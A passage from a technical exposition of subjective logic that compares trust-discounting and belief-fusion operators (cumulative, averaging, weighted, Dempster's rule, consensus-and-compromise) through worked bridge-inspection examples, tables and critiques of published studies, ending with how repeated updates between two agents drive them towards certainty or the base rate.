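No choice of g can reproduce the standard operator, because g would have to depend on Bob's uncertainty as well as on Ann's trust. If L is the standard operator's limit, the total evidence after discounting satisfies 1/R′ = 1/(pR) + 1/L. But when Bob has little evidence, the limit hardly matters, and the standard operator is close to multiplying his evidence by p. Splitting reports works because each portion is too small for the limit to affect it.

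Multiplying evidence removes the chocolate problem. Halving the sum of two amounts gives the same result as halving each and then adding them, so the order of fusing and discounting no longer matters. With g = 0.6, Alice receives 13.6 pieces of evidence in either order. The operator also keeps the ratio of belief to disbelief, leaves a vacuous opinion vacuous and never reduces uncertainty.

The drawback is that the operator isn't associative, so the result depends on how the steps in a chain are grouped. Suppose Carol has 8 favourable pieces of evidence about the bridge, Bob's trust in Carol and Ann's trust in Bob are both (0.8, 0, 0.2), and g is the belief part of trust. If Bob discounts Carol's opinion and Ann then discounts what he passes on, she ends up with 0.8 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.12 pieces. If Bob instead tells Ann how far he trusts Carol, Ann can derive her own trust in Carol and apply it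 to Carol's opinion directly. She discounts Bob's 8 pieces of evidence about Carol to 6.4, which gives her a belief in Carol of 0.76 and leaves her with 6.1 pieces about the bridge.

Škorić and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because the path the evidence takes determines the grouping. In the update rule, each agent reports an opinion it has already discounted and fused, so the figure of 5.12 applies. The standard operator avoids the ambiguity only in its belief-only form. With the base-rate-sensitive operator and base rates of 0.5, the two routes in the example give beliefs of 0.65 and 0.69.

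They also construct an associative version by setting g to Ann's favourable evidence about Bob divided by a fixed threshold. The threshold must exceed the favourable evidence behind any trust opinion in the network. This version has the neatest algebra, as the table shows, but it takes no account of wrong reports, and they don't claim it is the right one to use.

| Property | Standard (belief-only) | Evidence-based | Evidence-based with threshold |
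|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping the steps of a chain differently gives the same result | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fusing a source's reports before or after discounting gives the same result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fusing two opinions about a source before or after applying them gives the same result | No | No | Yes |

Only the threshold version has the last property, but an operator does not need it. If two separate bodies of evidence each persuade Ann to trust Bob completely, she should still count his report only once. If she applied each body of evidence to the report and then fused the results, she would count it twice.

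### Two kinds of doubt

The choice between the operators depends on what Ann doubts. Suppose Bob reports 1,000 inspections, but Ann knows that his office records every inspection twice. He has 500 independent pieces of evidence, in the same proportions. Multiplying his evidence by 0.5 is therefore correct, while the standard operator would leave her with fewer than 2 pieces, which is far too few.

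Suppose that Bob's office is honest about its numbers, but Ann thinks there is an even chance that Bob never visited the bridge and made everything up. If he invented the inspections, a thousand of them are no better evidence than eight. However many he reports, her probability shouldn't rise above 0.75, halfway between certainty and her base rate of 0.5. The standard operator keeps her probability within this limit. If he reports a thousand inspections, multiplying the evidence by 0.5 would leave her with 500 pieces and a probability of 0.998.

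The difference becomes very large when trust is low. If a source that Ann trusts at 0.01 reports 10,000 favourable inspections, the evidence-based operator gives her 100 pieces of evidence and a probability of 0.99, while the standard operator gives her a probability of 0.505. Škorić and colleagues acknowledge that opinions close to full belief can overwhelm direct evidence even when they come through a barely trusted user. Excluding dogmatic opinions doesn't prevent this, because a source that exaggerates can still report a very large finite amount of evidence.

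In the chocolate example, if Bob is a fraud, his Monday and Tuesday results are both worthless. Discounting them separately treats his honesty on each day as independent, so Alice should combine the results before discounting them. Škorić and colleagues point out that subjective logic already requires this, because it allows each trust link to appear only once in a calculation. The two orders ought to give different results when the doubt concerns Bob himself. However, agents following the update rule keep no record of earlier reports, so they can't combine them first.

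Škorić and colleagues raise a further objection that this defence doesn't answer. If Bob is either reliable or worthless, Ann's uncertainty has two peaks, one near his probability and one spread around the base rate. A single opinion can't represent that shape. The standard operator gets the average right, which is enough for a single decision, but it only approximates how much later evidence should change her belief.

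Since p is the probability that Bob is a good source, the standard operator fits the update rule better. The evidence-based operator suits sources whose honesty isn't in doubt but whose evidence is partly stale, duplicated or irrelevant. A modeller who doubts both the source's honesty and the quality of its evidence could scale the evidence for quality and then discount the result for the risk of deception.

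### Chains of trust

Opinions often reach Ann through several people. Jøsang (2016), in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, illustrates how each link in such a chain weakens trust. Suppose Dave inspects the bridge and finds 8 favourable pieces of evidence. He tells Carol, who tells Bob, who tells Ann. Carol, Bob and Ann each discount the opinion once and add no evidence of their own. At p = 0.5, the standard operator multiplies Dave's belief of 0.8 by 0.5³ = 0.125, which gives Ann a belief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.9 and a probability of 0.55. Multiplying the evidence by 0.125 instead leaves one of the eight pieces and gives a probability of 0.67.

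The next table uses a more realistic trust at every link, based on 8 right reports and 2 wrong ones, which gives b_T = 0.67 and p = 0.75. The evidence-based operator uses g = p.

| Operator | Evidence after one discount | Evidence after three | Probability after three | Probability after three if Dave has 998 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | 2.29 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Base-rate-sensitive | 3 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
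| Opposite-belief | 4 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Evidence-based | 6 | 3.38 | 0.81 | 0.998 |

The opposite-belief operator gives the lowest probability, even though it keeps more evidence than the belief-only operator, because it counts part of Dave's favourable evidence against safety. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope doubt that this operator makes sense in a chain of more than two links, since the enemy of your enemy's enemy needn't be your enemy.

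When Dave has plenty of evidence, the evidence-based operator hardly dilutes his opinion. If he starts with 998 favourable pieces of evidence and every listener has a trust of 0.9, the uncertainty first exceeds one half at the seventh retelling under the standard operator and at the fifty-ninth under the evidence-based one. This slow dilution would be reasonable if each retelling lost a tenth of the records, but not if each retelling had a one-in-ten chance of being made up.

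Škorić and colleagues tested the operators on a small network in which only the last of seven users had direct evidence about a proposition. When every link rested on 10,000 favourable pieces of evidence, the evidence-based operator delivered 9,998 pieces to the first user and the belief-only operator delivered 1,999. They describe this as a large loss, but the difference in probability is tiny, since the proposition's probability is above 0.999 in both cases.

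Another of their tests showed a clearer difference between the operators. The last user first had 10 favourable and 90 unfavourable pieces of evidence about the proposition, and the unfavourable evidence then rose to 900 pieces. The evidence-based operator produced about 4.2 favourable pieces both times, while the unfavourable pieces rose from 37 to 375. With the belief-only operator, the unfavourable evidence rose only from 0.28 to 0.32, and the favourable evidence fell from 0.03 to 0.004. The total was already close to its limit, so the extra unfavourable evidence mostly displaced the favourable evidence.

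Škorić and colleagues expected evidence at the end of the chain to grow in proportion to evidence at its source, and they counted the result against the standard operator. But an operator that multiplies evidence passes this test by construction. They accept that such experiments can't prove which method is right, because there is no known correct answer to compare with. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller likewise describe the lack of a benchmark as a fundamental problem for models of discounting, and call the value of long chains of trust debatable.

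## Fusing the discounted opinion with one's own

After discounting, Ann has two opinions about the bridge, her own and a weakened version of Bob's. How much she gains from merging them depends on how much of Bob's evidence is new to her. Suppose she trusts him fully and each of them has read eight favourable inspection reports. Together they have read sixteen reports if none overlap, twelve if they have four in common, and eight if they read the same ones. Both of them hold b = 0.8 and u = 0.2 in every case, so she can't tell from the opinions which case she is in. She has to find out some other way and choose the fusion operator to match.

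### Adding and averaging evidence

Cumulative fusion adds the two opinions' evidence counts, and averaging fusion averages them. Weighted fusion takes a mean weighted by each opinion's confidence, c = 1 − u. The table gives each operator for two opinions, A and B, that share a base rate, where r and b refer to any one answer.

| Fusion | Evidence count r | Belief mass b | Uncertainty mass u |
|---|---|---|---|
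| Cumulative | r_A + r_B | (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B) | u_A·u_B / (u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B) |
| Averaging | (r_A + r_B) / 2 | (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B) | 2·u_A·u_B / (u_A + u_B) |
| Weighted | (c_A·r_A + c_B·r_B) / (c_A + c_B) | (c_A·b_A·u_B + c_B·b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B − 2·u_A·u_B) | (c_A + c_B)·u_A·u_B / (u_A + u_B − 2·u_A·u_B) |

The formulas for the masses follow from those for the evidence. Since u = W/(W + R), the total evidence R equals W(1/u − 1). Adding the totals of A and B therefore gives 1/u = 1/u_A + 1/u_B − 1. This rearranges into the cumulative formula for u. Under averaging, 1/u is the mean of 1/u_A and 1/u_B. The prior weight W cancels in every case.

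The appendix in which Alvim and colleagues define the operators misprints the confidence weight c as one minus the sum of the belief masses. That quantity is the uncertainty u, so the formula as printed would give the most weight to the most uncertain agent. The weight should be 1 − u.

*Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) matches each operator to a kind of situation. Cumulative fusion suits sources with independent evidence, such as fingerprint, voice and face sensors checking the same person's identity, where each extra sensor reduces the uncertainty. Averaging fusion suits a jury, because all the jurors watched the same trial and a twelfth juror adds another interpretation but no new evidence. Weighted fusion suits a group of doctors discussing a diagnosis, where some have a definite view and others have none.

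Averaging fusion and weighted fusion differ in whether a vacuous opinion, one with no evidence behind it, affects the result. Suppose one doctor has eight pieces of evidence for a diagnosis and nine have none. Averaging fusion gives the group 0.8 pieces of evidence and a probability of 0.64, while weighted fusion keeps all eight pieces and gives a probability of 0.9. Jøsang describes the choice in terms of what the source with no evidence wants. A juror with no opinion may want the group's verdict to reflect that, whereas a doctor with no opinion may prefer to leave the decision to those who have one.

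Neither averaging fusion nor weighted fusion is quite right for shared evidence. Suppose Ann has read eight favourable reports and Bob has read only two of those eight. Bob has nothing to add, so Ann should still have eight pieces of evidence after fusing their opinions. Averaging fusion reduces them to 5 and weighted fusion to about 5.7. Both operators work better when people have interpreted the same evidence differently than when they have seen different amounts of it.

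Three properties summarise how the operators behave:

| Fusion | Idempotent | Associative | Vacuous opinion is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | No | Yes | Yes |
| Averaging | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted | Yes | No | Yes |

Idempotence means that fusing two identical opinions returns the same opinion. Associativity means that how the opinions are grouped doesn't affect the result. A vacuous opinion is neutral if fusing it with another opinion leaves that opinion unchanged.

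Averaging fusion averages the agents' evidence rather than their probabilities. If Ann has no evidence and Bob has eight favourable pieces, their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. Averaging fusion gives four favourable pieces and a probability of 0.83, which is above the midpoint of 0.7. In general, the result is a weighted mean of the two probabilities, with weights proportional to W + R. Weighted fusion also gives a weighted mean, but with weights proportional to R. When both agents have far more evidence than W, the two operators give nearly the same result. With 100 and 50 pieces of favourable evidence, averaging fusion gives 75 and weighted fusion gives 75.2. The choice between them matters mainly when an agent has very little evidence, which is common after discounting.

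Cumulative fusion can take the probability above or below both of the originals, because each opinion includes the base rate, which counts as W pieces of evidence, and fusion counts the base rate once instead of twice. This result is sensible if the evidence is independent, since two agents who each have good reasons to believe something should then be more confident together than either was alone.

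*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) merges labels from several human annotators by treating each label as an opinion, discounting it by the annotator's reliability and then adding the evidence through cumulative fusion. On synthetic data with five possible labels and ten annotators of varying reliability and confidence, this method recovered the true label distributions better than majority voting or the share of annotators who chose each label. Removing unreliable annotators improved every method, but it changed the fused distributions much less than those produced by voting, because discounting had already reduced the influence of those annotators. The simulation corrupted each annotator's labels independently, so it met the independence condition that cumulative fusion needs. It didn't include other fusion operators, so the results support taking reliability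 and confidence into account more than they support adding evidence in particular.

### One update with each operator

Suppose Ann and Bob both hold the opinion b = 0.6 and u = 0.4, and Ann's trust in Bob is 0.5. Each opinion has a probability of 0.8 and represents three pieces of evidence. Discounting turns Bob's opinion into b = 0.3 and u = 0.7, which has a probability of 0.65 and represents 0.86 of a piece of evidence.

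Cumulative fusion adds the evidence, giving 3 + 0.86 = 3.86. Averaging fusion halves that to 1.93. Weighted fusion weights the two amounts of evidence by their confidences, 0.6 and 0.3, giving (0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.86)/0.9 = 2.29. The table shows Ann's new opinion and the probabilities she would reach if she didn't trust Bob at all or trusted him completely.

| Fusion | Evidence, p = 0.5 | Belief, p = 0.5 | Uncertainty, p = 0.5 | Probability, p = 0.5 | Probability, p = 0 | Probability, p = 1 |
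|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 3.86 | 0.659 | 0.341 | 0.829 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Averaging | 1.93 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 0.745 | 0.714 | 0.8 |
| Weighted | 2.29 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.767 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ann and Bob began with identical opinions. If Bob's evidence is independent of Ann's, her confidence should rise, as it does under cumulative fusion. If they have the same evidence, her probability should stay at 0.8. But averaging and weighted fusion both lower it, even though Bob, a friend she half trusts, agrees with her.

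The discounting step causes this. Averaging and weighted fusion are idempotent, but Ann fuses her opinion with a weakened copy of it, whose probability has moved from 0.8 to 0.65, towards the base rate of 0.5. Both operators treat the copy as a separate opinion and return a probability between 0.65 and 0.8. However, the added uncertainty in the discounted opinion represents Ann's doubts about Bob, not evidence against the bridge.

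Averaging fusion has a further problem at low trust. If Ann gives Bob no trust, discounting makes his opinion vacuous, and averaging that opinion with hers halves her evidence. Her probability falls to 0.714, further than if she half trusted him, even though she meant to ignore him. Weighted fusion avoids this because it gives the vacuous opinion no weight. The fall in her probability is then largest when her trust is near one half, and is zero when she trusts him fully or not at all.

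Ann would also lose evidence by listening if she had read the hundred balanced reports. Bob's eight favourable pieces of evidence count as 1.33 after discounting by her trust of 0.5. Averaging fusion cuts her total from 100 to about 51, although her probability only moves from 0.5 to 0.506. Weighted fusion leaves her with about 71. The loss makes her easier to influence next time, and the effect accumulates if the agents repeat the step.

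The misprinted weight in Alvim and colleagues' appendix would make Ann's probability 0.725 instead of 0.767 in the main example. Anyone checking an implementation of weighted fusion can use this example to detect the error.

### Several neighbours at once

The notation of the update rule suggests that Ann fuses several neighbours' opinions one after another. This works for cumulative fusion, because the order in which she adds evidence doesn't affect the total, but not for averaging or weighted fusion.

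Suppose three opinions have 0, 0 and 8 pieces of evidence. Their average is 2.67. If Ann first averages the two empty opinions and then averages the result with the third, she gets 4. If she first averages one empty opinion with the third, she gets 4, and averaging that with the other empty opinion gives 2. The last opinion receives half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half.

The rule puts Ann's own opinion first, so fusing from left to right quickly reduces its weight. With ten neighbours, her opinion should have a weight of 1/11. Averaging in pairs instead gives it 1/1024, and gives 1/2 to the opinion of whichever neighbour comes last.

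Weighted fusion ignores empty opinions, so it handles the example with two of them correctly in any order. When everybody has some evidence, the result still depends on the order. For counts of 2, 2 and 8, Ann gets 4.67 if she fuses all three at once, 5.69 if she fuses the two smaller counts first, and 4.20 if she leaves one of the smaller counts until last.

van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, therefore define weighted fusion for any number of sources together. On evidence counts, the definition is

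r = Σ c_i·r_i / Σ c_i.

For the masses, let N be the number of sources, U the product of all their uncertainties, and U_i the product of all the uncertainties except that of source i. Then

b = Σ c_i·b_i·U_i / (Σ U_i − N·U)  and  u = (Σ c_i)·U / (Σ U_i − N·U).

The other two operators have similar forms. For cumulative fusion, b = Σ b_i·U_i / (Σ U_i − (N − 1)·U), and for averaging fusion, b = Σ b_i·U_i / Σ U_i. The formulas for u have the same denominators, with numerator U for cumulative fusion and N·U for averaging fusion. These formulas apply when every source has some uncertainty. Weighted fusion also needs at least one source with some evidence; otherwise, the result is vacuous.

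The printed formula for weighted fusion has a small error in the denominator. U_i should be the product of the other sources' uncertainties, but the formula repeats the uncertainty of source i instead. The error has no effect with two sources, but with three sources whose uncertainties are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the fused masses add up to about 0.71 instead of 1. The paper's numerical results agree with the corrected formula.

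When opinions concern a single fact, opposing evidence should cancel, but van der Heijden and colleagues recommend adding all the evidence first and cancelling only when someone has to make a decision. Suppose Ann has eight pieces of evidence for a claim, Bob has eight against it, and Carol has two for it. Adding everything gives ten for and eight against, a probability of 0.55. If Ann and Bob merge first and cancel at once, they have no evidence left. Carol's two pieces then decide the result, raising the probability to 0.75, only because she spoke last. An agent that updates over many rounds would therefore have to keep its uncancelled evidence alongside the opinion it acts on.

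### Opinions without uncertainty

A dogmatic opinion overrides every opinion that has some uncertainty. If u_A is zero, all three sets of two-source formulas reduce to b = b_A and u = 0, whatever B believes.

The standard discounting operator limits how much evidence gets through, so Ann's dogmatic neighbour Bob can override her only if she trusts him completely. The evidence-based operator has no such limit, so it doesn't protect her. Neither operator helps if Ann herself is dogmatic. The rule doesn't discount her own opinion, so nothing that other people say with any uncertainty can change her mind.

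When two dogmatic opinions disagree, the cumulative formula becomes zero divided by zero. The fused opinion is then a weighted average of the two, but the opinions don't determine the weights, because both rest on infinite evidence and the two infinities can't be compared. The modeller has to decide how fast each opinion's uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The opinion whose uncertainty shrinks faster has more evidence and should get more weight. The formula printed by van der Heijden and colleagues gives it less, although this makes no difference when the weights are equal.

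They also corrected an earlier multi-source definition of cumulative and averaging fusion, which divided by zero when two sources were dogmatic and a third was not, because every U_i then contained at least one zero. Their correction discards the third opinion and combines only the dogmatic ones. The formula then works, but in a large network, one source that carelessly reports zero uncertainty can still cause every non-dogmatic opinion to be discarded.

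### Dempster's rule and sharp conflict

Dempster's rule is older than these operators and works on a different principle. It multiplies the masses of the two sources, discards every product in which they support different answers, and rescales what remains:

b(x) = [b_A(x)·b_B(x) + b_A(x)·u_B + u_A·b_B(x)] / (1 − K)  and  u = u_A·u_B / (1 − K).

K is the conflict, the sum of b_A(x)·b_B(y) over all pairs of different answers. The rule is associative as long as the sources share a base rate, and a vacuous opinion is neutral, but the rule is not idempotent. In the worked example there is no conflict, and Ann's probability rises to 0.86, versus 0.829 under cumulative fusion.

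The difference grows when both sources have strong evidence. An opinion that rests on eight favourable pieces of evidence has an uncertainty of 0.2. For two such opinions, Dempster's rule multiplies the uncertainties to get 0.04, which corresponds to 48 pieces of evidence, whereas cumulative fusion gives 16. Multiplying makes sense if each source has an independent 20% chance of knowing nothing and is otherwise certainly right, but it makes less sense if the uncertainty reflects the small number of inspections.

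In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh published what became the standard objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors consider three diagnoses. One gives the first diagnosis 0.99 and the second 0.01. The other gives the third diagnosis 0.99 and the second 0.01. Every combination conflicts except the one in which both doctors support the second diagnosis, so the total conflict K is 0.9999. Rescaling then raises the belief in the second diagnosis to 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

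Jøsang replies with the same numbers in another setting. Alice and Bob are choosing between three films. Alice strongly prefers the first and Bob the third, but each would accept the second. If neither will watch a film they have ruled out, the second is the only possible choice, and Dempster's rule correctly selects it. Jøsang concludes that the rule suits constraints that nobody may violate, so he calls it "belief constraint fusion". For the doctors, he recommends weighted fusion, which gives the first and third diagnoses 0.495 each if the doctors have equal weight.

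The reply explains the paradox well, but it makes the rule hard to test, because whenever an operator gives an absurd result, its defenders can say that it doesn't suit that kind of situation. The reply is useful only if the criteria for when the rule applies are clear before anyone sees the result. Here they are fairly clear. The rule treats an answer as impossible when an opinion gives it no belief mass and leaves no uncertainty, and a doctor's opinion rarely justifies that.

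Zadeh's result also depends on both doctors being dogmatic. If a listener trusts each of them at 0.99 and discounts their opinions before applying Dempster's rule, the first and third diagnoses receive about 0.49 each, and the second receives less than 0.02. This small discount removes the paradox, so an agent that always discounts its sources would rarely encounter it.

Consensus-and-compromise fusion is designed to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. In the version defined by van der Heijden and colleagues, the operator first keeps the belief that all sources share, which for each answer is the smallest mass any source gives it. Each source's remaining belief then counts for its own answer to the extent that the others are uncertain. Where remaining beliefs conflict, the operator assigns them to a set containing the competing answers. Finally, it rescales the compromise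 so that all the masses add up to one. For Zadeh's doctors, it gives 0.01 to the second diagnosis and 0.99 to "the first or the third". This seems to describe the state of the discussion better than the other operators' results do.

On a yes-or-no question, consensus-and-compromise fusion turns conflict into uncertainty, because a set containing both answers excludes nothing. Suppose one agent has eight pieces of evidence that the bridge is safe and another has eight that it isn't. All the operators put the probability at 0.5, but consensus-and-compromise fusion leaves an uncertainty of 0.68, compared with 0.2 for averaging and weighted fusion and 0.11 for cumulative fusion and Dempster's rule. The formula fails when the sources agree exactly, because there is nothing to compromise over and the rescaling step divides by zero. When opinions are almost identical, it works but reduces the uncertainty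 sharply, so two such agents with u = 0.4 end up near 0.16. For the doctors' case, Jøsang more recently proposed applying weighted fusion first and then turning conflicting belief into belief in sets of answers.

van der Heijden and colleagues compared the operators on three sources with opinions (b, d, u) of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

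| Fusion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.651 | 0.209 | 0.140 | 0.721 |
| Cumulative, then cancelling | 0.442 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.721 |
| Averaging | 0.509 | 0.164 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| Weighted | 0.562 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.708 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.738 | 0.184 | 0.078 | 0.777 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.629 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.723 |

The probabilities differ by about 0.1, while the uncertainties range from 0.08 to 0.56. In this example, the choice of operator matters little for a single decision but much more if the agent will hear further reports.

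### A test against known answers

Examples like these can show that an operator behaves strangely, but not how often it gives accurate results. Cerutti and colleagues measured accuracy in simulated networks where they knew the truth. Each network had 50 agents, each with its own randomly chosen probability of answering truthfully. The chance that one agent could contact another ranged from 5% to 25%.

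Agents first questioned each of their contacts between 2 and 29 times and formed a trust opinion from the numbers of true and false answers. One randomly chosen agent, the explorer, then estimated how truthful the others were. It asked its contacts for their opinions of agents it didn't know, discounted each reply by its trust in the contact, and fused the results. A contact that lied gave a random opinion. Cerutti and colleagues generated ten networks at each level of connection and explored each one 25 times.

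They compared the belief-only discounting operator and cumulative fusion with four alternative discounting operators. Three came from the geometric family described earlier, and the fourth was a simple one that a reviewer had suggested. All four used the same new fusion operator, which averages the belief, disbelief and uncertainty masses directly and weights each opinion by the explorer's trust in its source. Trust therefore affects the result in both discounting and fusion.

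One measure of error was the difference between the estimated and true probabilities that an agent answers truthfully. The other was the straight-line distance between the estimated and true opinions, with belief, disbelief and uncertainty as coordinates. The table gives the median errors. The standard operators' figures vary slightly because the researchers reran those operators for each comparison.

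| Discounting operator, with the new fusion | Probability error: new / standard | Rank score | Opinion error: new / standard | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, widest range | 0.141 / 0.144 | +5% | 0.415 / 0.585 | +56% |
| Simple | 0.156 / 0.155 | −5% | 0.454 / 0.608 | +54% |
| Geometric, second version | 0.143 / 0.142 | −8% | 0.457 / 0.584 | +45% |
| Geometric, third version | 0.163 / 0.145 | −19% | 0.607 / 0.593 | −14% |

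Cerutti and colleagues describe the best alternative as 5% closer to the truth in probability and 56% closer as an opinion. They calculated these percentages by ranking the paired differences by size and comparing the total ranks of the wins and losses, so they aren't reductions in error. The median errors fell by about 2% and 29%. Every difference was statistically significant, but the rank totals imply roughly 400,000 pairs, enough to make even trivial differences significant.

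The large improvement in opinion error is also hard to interpret. The true opinion in the simulation has no uncertainty, so estimates with less uncertainty score better, even when the explorer has little evidence. Belief-only discounting adds uncertainty by design, which this measure penalises. The probability error doesn't have this problem, and on that measure three of the four alternatives did worse than the standard operators.

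Because the experiment changed discounting and fusion together, it can't show which change helped. A better test would combine each discounting operator with each fusion operator and include sources with shared evidence, since liars who answer at random don't repeat one another's mistakes. The study gives little reason to stop using cumulative fusion on independent reports, and it didn't test averaging or weighted fusion.

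### Choosing an operator

Jøsang suggests choosing a fusion rule through a short series of questions. Dempster's rule applies if there should be no compromise between completely conflicting sources. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether two identical opinions should strengthen each other. If they should, cumulative fusion applies. If they shouldn't, averaging fusion applies when ignorance should weaken the result, and weighted fusion when it should have no effect. If a conflict must stay visible, an extra step turns conflicting belief into belief in a set of answers.

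Averaging fusion is usually a poor choice for an agent that discounts its neighbours, because completely distrusted sources can reduce the agent's evidence. Cumulative fusion is right for a neighbour's first report if the evidence behind it is independent, but not for repeats of that report. Weighted fusion is safer when evidence overlaps, but it loses some evidence whenever a partly trusted neighbour agrees.

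If the agent doesn't know how much evidence it shares with a fully trusted neighbour, it can still calculate a range. With eight favourable reports each, the combined total lies between eight and sixteen, which puts the probability between 0.9 and 0.94. If the agent would make the same decision at both ends of that range, the overlap doesn't matter. Conflicting opinions may call for something other than fusion. Jøsang gives the example of two distant base stations that both detect the same mobile phone at the same moment. The likely explanation is a fault in the system, so the sensible next step is to reconsider how far to trust each station. Averaging their reports would place the phone somewhere between them or leave its location open.

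## Repeating the update between two agents

When Ann and Bob keep talking, each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced, so a small distortion in a single update can grow. Alvim and colleagues simulated such conversations between two agents who update at the same time. Between them, the agents have only the evidence they started with.

### Two simulated conversations

In one example, Ann starts with belief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.6. Bob starts with belief 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.9. These opinions correspond to half a piece of favourable evidence for Ann and eight pieces for Bob. Each trusts the other at 0.5. Over 20 rounds, both probabilities move towards 1 under cumulative fusion, and towards 0.5 under averaging and weighted fusion.

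The paper plots these runs as curves. The table gives the values that the paper's formulas produce, using the corrected weight for weighted fusion. Each cell shows Ann's probability, then Bob's.

| Round | Cumulative | Averaging | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 / 0.900 | 0.600 / 0.900 | 0.600 / 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.739 / 0.902 | 0.657 / 0.836 | 0.673 / 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.807 / 0.908 | 0.663 / 0.764 | 0.685 / 0.874 |
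| 5 | 0.894 / 0.929 | 0.601 / 0.609 | 0.674 / 0.807 |
| 10 | 0.942 / 0.953 | 0.527 / 0.527 | 0.618 / 0.677 |
| 20 | 0.971 / 0.974 | 0.502 / 0.502 | 0.529 / 0.534 |

All three operators bring the agents to agreement, but at a value their evidence does not support, so measuring agreement alone would miss the error. Even if the agents trusted each other completely and their evidence were independent, their 8.5 pieces of evidence would justify a probability of only 0.905. Under cumulative fusion, Bob's probability exceeds this in the second round. Under averaging fusion, the agents are within 0.01 of each other by the fifth round, and then their shared probability falls to the base rate.

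The other example is the pair from the previous section, who both start at 0.8 and trust each other at 0.5. The next table continues from their first update and gives each agent's evidence count and probability.

| Round | Cumulative | Averaging | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 (0.800) | 3 (0.800) | 3 (0.800) |
| 1 | 3.86 (0.829) | 1.93 (0.745) | 2.29 (0.767) |
| 2 | 4.84 (0.854) | 1.29 (0.696) | 1.77 (0.734) |
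| 5 | 8.41 (0.904) | 0.45 (0.592) | 0.87 (0.652) |
| 10 | 15.7 (0.944) | 0.10 (0.523) | 0.31 (0.567) |
| 20 | 32.7 (0.971) | 0.005 (0.501) | 0.05 (0.511) |

Ann and Bob agree, but their opinions don't stay at 0.8 under any of the operators. As they repeat the update, they either become certain that the bridge is safe or lose their grounds for believing it.

In his thesis, Oliveira adds a case of one-way trust. Ann and Bob again start at 0.6 and 0.9, and Ann trusts Bob at 0.5, but Bob doesn't trust Ann at all. Under cumulative fusion, Bob's opinion stays fixed and Ann's probability approaches 1. She gains 1.33 pieces of evidence from him every round, so by the sixth round she is more confident than he is, although he is her only source. Under weighted fusion, she settles at 0.7, the probability of Bob's discounted opinion. Averaging fusion again takes both agents to 0.5, because Bob's lack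 of trust in Ann halves his evidence every round.

### What the update should have done

Alvim and colleagues expected the agents who started at 0.6 and 0.9 to settle somewhere in between. The properties they wanted an update to have are:

- Idempotence: if both agents hold the same opinion, the update leaves it unchanged, however much or little they trust each other.
- Weak convergence: an agent's new probability lies between its old probability and its neighbour's, so the agent never moves away from the neighbour or past it.
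- Non-increasing uncertainty: communication doesn't make the agents less certain.

Oliveira gives two versions of the last property. The strict version forbids any rise in either agent's uncertainty, while the looser one forbids only a rise in the sum of the two agents' uncertainties. He would accept either, because he wants to keep the whole group from ending up with no beliefs.

Failures of weak convergence can take a few rounds to appear. In the example that starts at 0.6 and 0.9, cumulative fusion fails at once, because Bob moves from 0.900 to 0.902, away from Ann. Under averaging fusion, the agents move towards each other for two rounds, and Ann turns back towards 0.5 only in the third. Under weighted fusion, she turns back in the fourth, so a modeller who checked only a single update would miss both of these later failures.

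The next table shows when each property holds for every pair of opinions, assuming the agents trust each other equally and share a base rate. It uses the looser version of the uncertainty property.

| Property | Cumulative | Averaging | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Only at zero trust | Only at full trust | Only at zero or full trust |
| Weak convergence | Only at zero trust | Only at full trust | Only at zero or full trust |
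| Non-increasing uncertainty | At any trust | Only at full trust | Only at zero or full trust |

The 2024 paper concludes that all three updates lack all three properties. This overstates the case against cumulative fusion, which raises uncertainty only when opposing evidence cancels. Its problem is that uncertainty falls without new evidence, so non-increasing uncertainty alone is a poor test of a good update.

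The table also shows that averaging and weighted fusion have all three properties at full trust. If Ann and Bob trusted each other completely, averaging would take them from 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.84 in one round, and weighted fusion would take them to 0.88. In both cases they would stay there. These two operators fail at partial trust because of the discounting that comes before them.

Oliveira also requires that an update use only current opinions, reasoning that these already contain everything relevant from the past. But without a record of her sources, Ann can't notice that Bob is repeating himself.

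### How cumulative fusion produces certainty

Suppose the agents hold identical opinions and trust each other at p. Each round, an agent with r pieces of evidence for an answer and R in total receives a discounted copy of the same opinion and adds it to its own:

r(t+1) = r(t) · (1 + g), where g = pW/(W + (1 − p)R).

The factor g is the share of the evidence that survives discounting. As long as p is below 1, the total gain in a round, gR, can't exceed the cap of pW/(1 − p) derived earlier. For p = 0.5 and W = 2, that is two pieces per round. As R grows, the gain approaches this cap, so the evidence eventually grows in a nearly straight line and uncertainty falls as

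u ≈ (1 − p)/(p·t).

At half trust this is about 1/t, which gives 0.05 after 20 rounds. The actual uncertainty is 0.058 because the early gains are well below the cap.

At full trust there is no cap and g = 1, so evidence doubles every round. If the agents start with different amounts, both hold the sum after the first round and the doubling starts in the second. Two agents with three pieces each would have 3,072 pieces each after ten rounds, although they began with six between them.

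Trust therefore affects how fast the agents become certain but not whether they do. Starting from 0.8, they take the following number of rounds to pass 0.99:

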